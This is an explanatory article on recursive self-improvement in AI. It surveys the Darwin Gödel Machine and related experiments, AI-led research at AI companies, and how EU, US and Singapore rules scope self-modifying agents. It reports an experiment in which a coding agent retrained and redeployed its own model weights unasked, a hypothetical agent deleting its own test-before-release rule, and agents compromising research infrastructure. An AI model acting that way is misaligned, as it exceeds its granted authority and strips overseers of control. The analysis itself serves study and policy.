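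In recursive self-improvement, each gain must also make the system better at producing the next one. An agent that rewrites its prompt and then solves more maths problems has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if the agent also becomes better at rewriting prompts. The clearest theoretical example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for changes, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. Practical systems rely on tests instead of proofs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the level of improving its own ability to improve itself.

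Chen and colleagues make a different distinction. They call improvement "bounded" when the system tries to do better on a fixed outside standard, and "open-ended" when it also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed are about bounded improvement, mostly with an automatic score and a person who checks the outcome. The two distinctions can conflict. An agent that kept rewriting its own scoring rules would meet their definition of open-ended improvement, even if it never got better at improving itself and its gains didn't build on one another.

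AI companies don't agree on the term either. Some apply it whenever AI contributes in any way to improving a model, and others only when AI does all the work, according to an Associated Press report in CityNews, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI uses it to mean that AI helps develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This definition allows for human involvement, and OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, assess results and decide what to release.

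On the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development, under human supervision. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before, but that the process was not yet fully automatic. Neither company had achieved recursive self-improvement on the strictest definition.

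MiniMax, a Chinese developer, falls between the two. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's coding performance. In each round it analysed failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. In the company's everyday research, the model handles 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow, and people step in for critical decisions.

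A model that helps to build its successor also leaves its own weights unchanged. This counts as self-modification only if the "self" is a whole line of models or the company that makes them. Companies have long used their earlier products to help improve later ones, but the share of the work that the models do might be new. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure is an attempt to measure that share, which the word "recursive" does not indicate.

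### The agent that replaced its own model

A system can also modify itself when nobody asked it to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment with two copies of one model, both loaded from the same weights file. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain. The model was Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

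The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, a user might ask it to subtract 1.09 from every rating in a table and put the results in a new column. At first the application got none of the test queries right, so any later improvement would be easy to see. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled the queries. They didn't mention training, weights or replacing the model. But the agent had access to the application's code, the weights, and tools for testing and training, and it could put a new model into service.

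The agent concluded that the shared model was the problem, so it trained the model further on kelp and replaced the old version with the new one. The next copy of the agent to start up would run on weights that an earlier copy had chosen to change. Nobody had separately authorised that, although training and deploying a model are both ordinary engineering tasks.

Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The set-up made retraining unusually attractive, since no model could have learned kelp beforehand and the agent had everything it needed. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary request can lead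 to self-modification, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real companies.

Small changes to the set-up would have meant that the agent no longer counted as modifying itself, though it would have been just as capable. If it had been able to read the weights but not replace them, it could only have recommended retraining. If a person had had to approve each new model, Lin and colleagues would not have counted the system as self-evolving. If the application had run on a different model from the agent's, the same retraining would have been routine maintenance of separate software.

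However, access alone isn't enough. A version of Qwen3.5 with only 2 billion parameters made no edits to its weights when Fan and colleagues gave it the same task and tools. A system modifies itself when it has both the ability and the opportunity. Its owners can quickly grant or withdraw the opportunity by changing a file's write permissions.

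## Does self-modification make systems more capable?

An agent that can change its own scaffold can become much better at the tasks researchers test it on. In one experiment, an agent that rewrote its own code went from repairing 20 per cent of a set of software bugs to repairing 50 per cent. But people who rank self-modification as the highest stage of AI usually expect each improvement to help produce the next one, not just a single gain of that size.

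### The compounding argument

The idea that self-modification could make systems more capable goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chen and colleagues call it one of the oldest ideas in the field. The strongest argument for it is that a better method of finding improvements could help with every later improvement, including changes to the method itself.

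A short calculation shows what this would take. Suppose the first round of self-modification adds 10 points on an open-ended scale of capability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹

| r | Gain after 10 rounds | Gain after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
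| 1 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

The total levels off at 10/(1 − r) when r is below 1, grows steadily without limit when r is exactly 1, and accelerates when r is above 1.

The argument does identify a real threshold at r = 1, but a system can modify itself without reaching it. With r at 0.5, a system could rewrite itself every day for a year and gain almost nothing after the first week. r rises as the system gets better at improving itself and falls as the easy improvements run out, so it could be above 1 for a while and then drop.

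A short experiment can't easily show which side of the threshold a system is on. After three rounds, the total gain is 27.1 points if r is 0.9 and 33.1 if r is 1.1, a difference that noise in the tests could easily hide. Most benchmark scores also stop at 100 per cent, so gains must eventually shrink even if the system keeps improving.

The value of r describes gains per round, so gains per month also depend on how long each round takes. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press (carried by CityNews) that the process speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. If each round took half as long as the last, equal gains per round would mean accelerating gains per month. If each round cost twice as much as the last, a developer with a fixed budget would soon have to stop.

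### Proving a change or testing it

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 takes the cautious approach to self-modification:

1. The machine starts with a program for its task and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise.
2. While the program works on the task, a second part of the machine, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about possible rewrites.
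3. If the searcher proves that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search, the machine makes it.
4. The new version carries on, perhaps with a different proof searcher as well as a different way of doing the task.

If the axioms are correct, no rewrite can make the machine worse by its own standard, but the proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Even a tool for running tests may not help, because its effect depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to prove in advance what a language model will do with a new tool. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that implementation was not feasible until capable language-model agents arrived.

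The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues tests its changes instead, and keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. This agent uses a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
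2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more.
5. If it works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to the weight

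w = σ(10(α − 0.5)) / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's success rate, n is the number of its working offspring, and σ is again the sigmoid function. An agent that succeeds half the time and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the system picks it about half as often as the stronger agent with four offspring.

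Weak agents get a chance to be modified further because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of the best bug-repairing agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would make such a change only if it could prove it worthwhile in the long run.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot (a set of programming exercises in several languages). They compared it with three reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never got better. Another had no archive and always changed the latest working agent. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent to change.

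| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Improver fixed | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version with a fixed improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So most of the benefit came from searching for a better scaffold, which a fixed improver can do. Letting the improver change added the remaining 11 and 10 points. Self-modification without the archive produced almost no gain.

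There is some direct evidence that the full system also became better at changing itself. About 51 per cent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent for the version with a fixed improver. The Polyglot result is also unlikely to be luck, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the full system cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench Verified, while the versions without a changing improver or an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of its advantage might therefore come from the extra spending.

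The discoveries were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view files by line and replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, an agent that people had developed over more than a year. It still did worse than the best commercial agents of the time.

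The underlying models stayed fixed throughout. In the notation A = (θ, Σ), only the scaffold Σ changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the improved scaffolds also helped other models:

| Benchmark | Model used in testing | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
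| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The scaffold for repairing bugs transferred well, especially to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot scaffold barely helped either Claude model, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this result as evidence that the gains generalise. That scaffold may have fixed problems that mainly affected o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold raised the Polyglot score by 17.8 points, slightly more than the 16.5 points gained from 80 rounds of self-modification.

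The gains also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that had improved itself on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. The agent that had improved itself on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller gain over the starting agent's 20 per cent.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can improve its ability to modify itself only indirectly. Its design relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at changing its own code, which is reasonable because both are programming tasks. The assumption would not extend to an agent that got better at an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry. People designed the step that suggests what to change, and the agent can't edit it.

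Researchers have proposed several ways to improve on this design. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into a single program that can edit all of itself. Jenny Zhang led the work on both *Hyperagents* and the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

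This didn't help with coding. The new system rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the original had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then had the agent predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and, in a separate task, write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times, and the table shows the median scores on tasks kept back for testing.

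| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Editable improver | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Editable improver, no archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The starting agent scored 0 on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the model knew nothing about papers. During one run, a version that accepted 94 per cent of papers was right 52 per cent of the time, so much of the rise to 0.71 came from answering in the right format. The version that people had adapted by hand is a better baseline. The editable improver did slightly better than that version on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. It roughly matched the engineers' work without their help, which is useful but far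 from an explosion in capability.

The best evidence that the improver itself got better comes from a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvers that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, prevented further changes to them, and gave each 50 rounds to build a grader. The median gain was 0.63, while the original improver gained nothing. When they moved only the improver, without the rest of the agent, the gain was still 0.62. Here too the starting score was 0 because of the format, so the original improver was a weak baseline.

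The transferred improvers had developed some useful methods. One recorded scores over time and wrote notes on what to try next. It noted, for example, that version 55 judged papers too harshly, that a later correction had made the judgments too lenient, and that the next version should combine the strengths of two earlier ones.

The head start mostly disappeared in a longer run. After 200 rounds with editing switched back on, the systems that began with a transferred improver scored 0.64 on grading, compared with 0.61 for those that began from scratch, and the difference was not significant. If gains compounded strongly, we might expect an early lead to grow. The result shows no such growth, though a ceiling on the score could hide it. When the system instead started from a good existing grader, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. Zhang, Zhao and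 colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

Tailin Zhou (2026) found in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* that the underlying model limits how much self-modification can help. One fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, played text-based games and rewrote both its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting the scaffold between attempts. Its progress score rose by 39.3 points in BabyAI, 33 in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack. It didn't improve at all on the hardest game, NLE, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack. The model rarely got far enough in NLE for the score to show which changes were helping, and no scaffold made up for the abilities it lacked.

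Like Starace, Zhou turned off the model's reasoning while it played, so some of the gain may have come from adding information to the scaffold that the model could have worked out during the game if reasoning had been on. The paper also cites a study in which automatic scaffold improvement did not beat simpler ways of using more computation on each task.

### AI that helps to build its successors

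These experiments don't change the model itself, so they miss what is probably the most important source of gains. AI companies keep training stronger models, and their current models do a growing share of that work. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude leads rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic rated its research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26 per cent figure covers work at level 4, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area measured.

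The share of work that Claude leads doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speedup might be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because people have to check the results. Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

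OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its staff unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

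OpenAI warned that some of the rise from 23 to 46 per cent may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026). A researcher who learns what agents are good at will get more successes from the same model, so the doubling doesn't mean that the agents became twice as capable. Researchers also used far more AI. The median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 worth in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's customer prices.

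People still supplied most of the important ideas. The researchers responsible for the first, largest phase of training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains why faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit, because a researcher with ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. Research also slows when people decide to pause it. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement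 learning on its latest models for two weeks.

For compounding, the most important result is how fast the models themselves improve. OpenAI tracks this with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. On that index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If each year counts as one round, r is 1 when the yearly gain stays constant and above 1 when it increases.

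That calculation is too rough to show that we have passed the threshold. The two figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, so the difference between them may not be a real acceleration. Spending on chips has also grown, which could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to the research. The value of r also depends on the scale, because 10 points near the top may represent a larger or smaller advance than 10 points near the bottom.

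All this work improves the company's whole process for making models, which includes its staff, data, chips and earlier models. If each new model is better at this work than the last, the gains could compound even though no system rewrites itself. A rule or ranking based only on whether systems modify themselves could therefore miss the most likely route to the outcome Good described.

### Good tests and expensive searches

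Every method that replaces proof with testing depends on the quality of the test. Chen and colleagues find that this is the common bottleneck across the 1,250 papers they reviewed. Self-improvement works best where a computer can check the answer reliably, as in mathematics and programming, and worst where a system has to rely on its own evaluation of its work. They cite an influential finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse when they try.

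A test can also reward the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study this with a mathematical model of a population that must choose between two actions. The first action succeeds in 70 per cent of generations and the second in the other 30, and anyone who picks the wrong action leaves no offspring. The population then grows fastest in the long run if a fraction p = 0.7 of its members choose the first action. If a fraction f choose it instead, the loss of growth per generation is

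p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose f starts at 0.6, but the test used to judge improvements wrongly gives its best score at 0.5. As the population moves from 0.6 to 0.5, its measured performance steadily improves, while its true loss rises from about 0.022 to 0.082. Lo and Zhao prove that generating more variants in each generation makes a population reach the wrong target sooner. This extra search helps when the test is right, although on hard problems its benefit approaches a ceiling.

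Even on a good test, the winning agent's score can overstate its ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select it, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. When a system chooses the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks, it tends to choose one that was lucky on those tasks.

Search is also slow and expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost about $350, and a full run took around two weeks. Agents with higher scores generally cost more to run, so each round can become more expensive than the last. The expense may still be worthwhile if thousands of people use the improved scaffold. But r has to stay high enough to justify the rising cost, and a company could often get a larger gain by switching to a newer model.

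*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. An experiment to establish it would need many rounds with equal budgets, new test tasks that the system had no part in choosing, and a scale that leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

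## How laws and safety rules decide which systems they cover

Lawmakers have to decide which AI systems to regulate without knowing whether self-improvement will ever accelerate. Some rules cover a type of system, such as anything that meets a legal definition of AI. Some apply when a system changes after its release, and others apply to models or companies above a threshold of capability, computing power or revenue.

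A single coding agent can show how differently these rules work. Suppose a small European company sells an agent that repairs the software of web shops. The agent runs on an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download, and the company hosts the model itself. During the year, three things change:

1. The company gives the agent a tool for releasing its repairs to the live shop without approval.
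2. The agent edits its own standing instructions and deletes a line that told it to run every test before a release.
3. The agent retrains its model on its past repairs and puts the new version into service, much as the agent in Irregular's experiment did.

### Rules for a type of system

The EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, including the requirement that a system infer its outputs from its input. Under Article 3 of the Act, such a system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model with fixed weights and a recommender that retrains every night both qualify. Self-modification alone is probably not enough, since a virus that rewrites its own code by a fixed recipe infers nothing.

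US federal law has an older definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces. It differs in one respect that could matter for agents:

| Definition | Whose objectives | Autonomy | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Explicit or implicit | Varies | Varies |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Explicit or implicit | Varies | Optional |
| US Code, title 15, section 9401(3) | "Human-defined" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

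The US definition refers to human-defined objectives, so read literally it leaves out a machine that generates its own aims, which Graffius calls autopoietic AI. This gap may never matter, because a court could decide that people gave such a machine its original objectives. The OECD's definition also referred to human-defined objectives until the OECD removed the phrase in 2023.

The EU AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go through the definition of an AI system phrase by phrase and conclude that an agent satisfies every part. They add that the Act regulates an agent and the model inside it separately. In the web shop example, the developer of the open-weights model has duties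 for the model, and the company that sells the agent has duties for the whole system.

The EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the EU's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. This worry seems weak for agents built on language models, because the list only gives examples and a request to run a command is an output that can influence a virtual environment. But the Commission says only that an agent will "typically" be an AI system, since people use the word "agent" for many different things, and it calls its views on agents preliminary.

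Once a system meets the definition, most of the Act's heavy duties depend on what the system is for. A system that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit generally counts as high-risk, however simple it is. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. The agent may be subject to few duties under the Act, but it may become high-risk, without any change to its model or loop, if its owner connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

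The Act's high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment also made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, and these systems could include many agents.

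The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines list agents, along with chatbots and avatars, as systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI. The duty covers two-way communication with a person, unless it is obvious that the other party is a machine, so it excludes systems that run in the background or communicate only with other machines. Developers must also mark synthetic text and images so that software can detect them, but source code is exempt. The coding agent would therefore have little to disclose while it repaired files, but much more if it started answering shoppers' emails.

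### Singapore's framework and the American renaming

Singapore has instead written guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched on 22 January 2026. The government describes it as the first of its kind (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework defines agentic AI as systems that can plan over several steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents. As Raji and Bashir point out, it states that there is no consensus on what an agent is and lists common features instead.

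A loose definition does less harm here than in a statute. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, and organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions whether or not they follow the framework. A company that is unsure whether its product is an agent can use the parts that seem relevant.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four things the framework asks organisations to do: assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. The reasons for a separate framework mostly concern what agents can access. Fintech News Singapore mentions that agents can update databases and make payments, and that people may trust an agent too much because it has worked well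 before.

The United States has no comparable framework, as Raji and Bashir also note. Its main general guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary too. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* criticises such frameworks for assuming that a person can observe what a system is doing and step in.

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but it does not change which systems the law covers. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The term therefore includes spam filters, although AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses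 human abilities. The order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition, but existing definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name*.

Renaming AI can make it unclear which systems a document covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms for AI on the websites of several federal departments. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached or come close to superintelligence. If Congress did that while federal agencies followed Trump's order to rename AI, "SI" would cover nearly all AI in agency documents but almost none in legislation.

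### Rules for changes after release

The AI Act calls certain changes to a system already on the market "substantial modifications". Under Article 3(23), in Digital Policy Alert's copy of the Act, a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

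The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to a change to "an AI system", so it can cover changes to either the weights or the scaffold. Even an edited prompt could qualify. Full retraining might not, depending on whether the provider planned it, so Compliance Kit's glossary for practitioners, *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, is too simple in listing retraining a high-risk system on new data as an example. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 explicitly excludes changes that the provider set out in advance and documented.

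A self-modifying agent fits this arrangement badly. A provider can plan for monthly retraining on a known kind of data, but would find it much harder to list in advance the edits an agent might make to its own instructions. The provider could set limits, for example by letting the agent add facts about a customer's software but not delete any safety rule. Without such limits and a record of each change, nobody could tell whether the agent still complied. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways their providers cannot trace do not currently meet the Act's requirements.

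The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical AI. Its guidance on "predetermined change control plans", finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer get future changes approved along with the device. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might be to retrain the software when hospitals buy new kinds of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still detects at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company can release a retrained version that passes without another application, but it has to apply again if it wants the software to look for tumours as well.

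Both approaches sort changes by how well they were planned and tested, which is a sensible basis for safety. Neither measures how much more capable a system has become, so a small unplanned change may require a new assessment even though a large planned gain can go ahead.

### When retraining creates a new provider

The EU has a separate rule for people who modify someone else's general-purpose model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they generally become the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Researchers measure this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

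The coding agent would come nowhere near that limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose the agent's model has 27 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit, a third of that, is about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the agent retrains the model on 10 million tokens of past repairs, it uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/500,000 of the limit. Even if it did this every night and each night counted towards the total, it would take almost 1,400 years to reach the limit.

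The threshold keeps thousands of small companies from having to document models they have barely altered. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Training on ten million tokens could teach an agent to ignore a particular kind of security warning, and the guidelines would treat that the same as teaching it a new query language. The company would still be responsible for the agent as a system, but it would have no duties as the provider of a new model.

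In-house experiments may fall outside the Act. The European Commission states that research, development and prototyping are exempt before a system or model reaches the market. If the agent retrained a model on a test machine and nobody used the result, the exemption would probably apply. It would end when the new version went into service, even if only for the company's own use.

### Thresholds for compute and revenue

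California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models based on the compute used to train them, not their purpose. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Any company that trains one must publish a report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the company's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally.

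New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*.

SB 53 counts the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original training, so a developer can push a model over the threshold by continuing to train it. But the count includes only training, so it stays the same if a company gives the model a better scaffold, connects it to a bank account or runs a thousand copies of it at once. The 27-billion-weight model in the example used about one-fortieth of the threshold compute, so the law doesn't apply to it, whatever the agent built around it can do.

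Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins. Capability tests come later, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually covers fewer of the models that could cause harm. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission (2025) lists this threshold among the parts of the Act that can be updated.

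The Commission can also use its judgement to designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk. According to its page on agents, a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. Autonomy can therefore help determine whether a model has to meet the Act's strictest rules for models, even though it does little to determine whether the system containing that model counts as an AI system.

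The US government has tried to set scope directly by capability. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" and uses a secret benchmark to determine which models belong to it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the resulting oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to score below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

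### Thresholds for automated AI research

None of the thresholds above refers to self-improvement, but the safety frameworks of the largest AI companies do. The comparison below uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so their exact wording matters less than the kind of test each sets.

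| Company | One threshold | A further threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | AI progress speeds up so much that two years' worth takes one year |
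| Google DeepMind | AI has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

None of the thresholds in the table require a model to change itself, so they also cover AI that speeds up work on its successors without rewriting itself. An agent that rewrote its own prompt every hour would cross one only if the rewriting made it a much better researcher.

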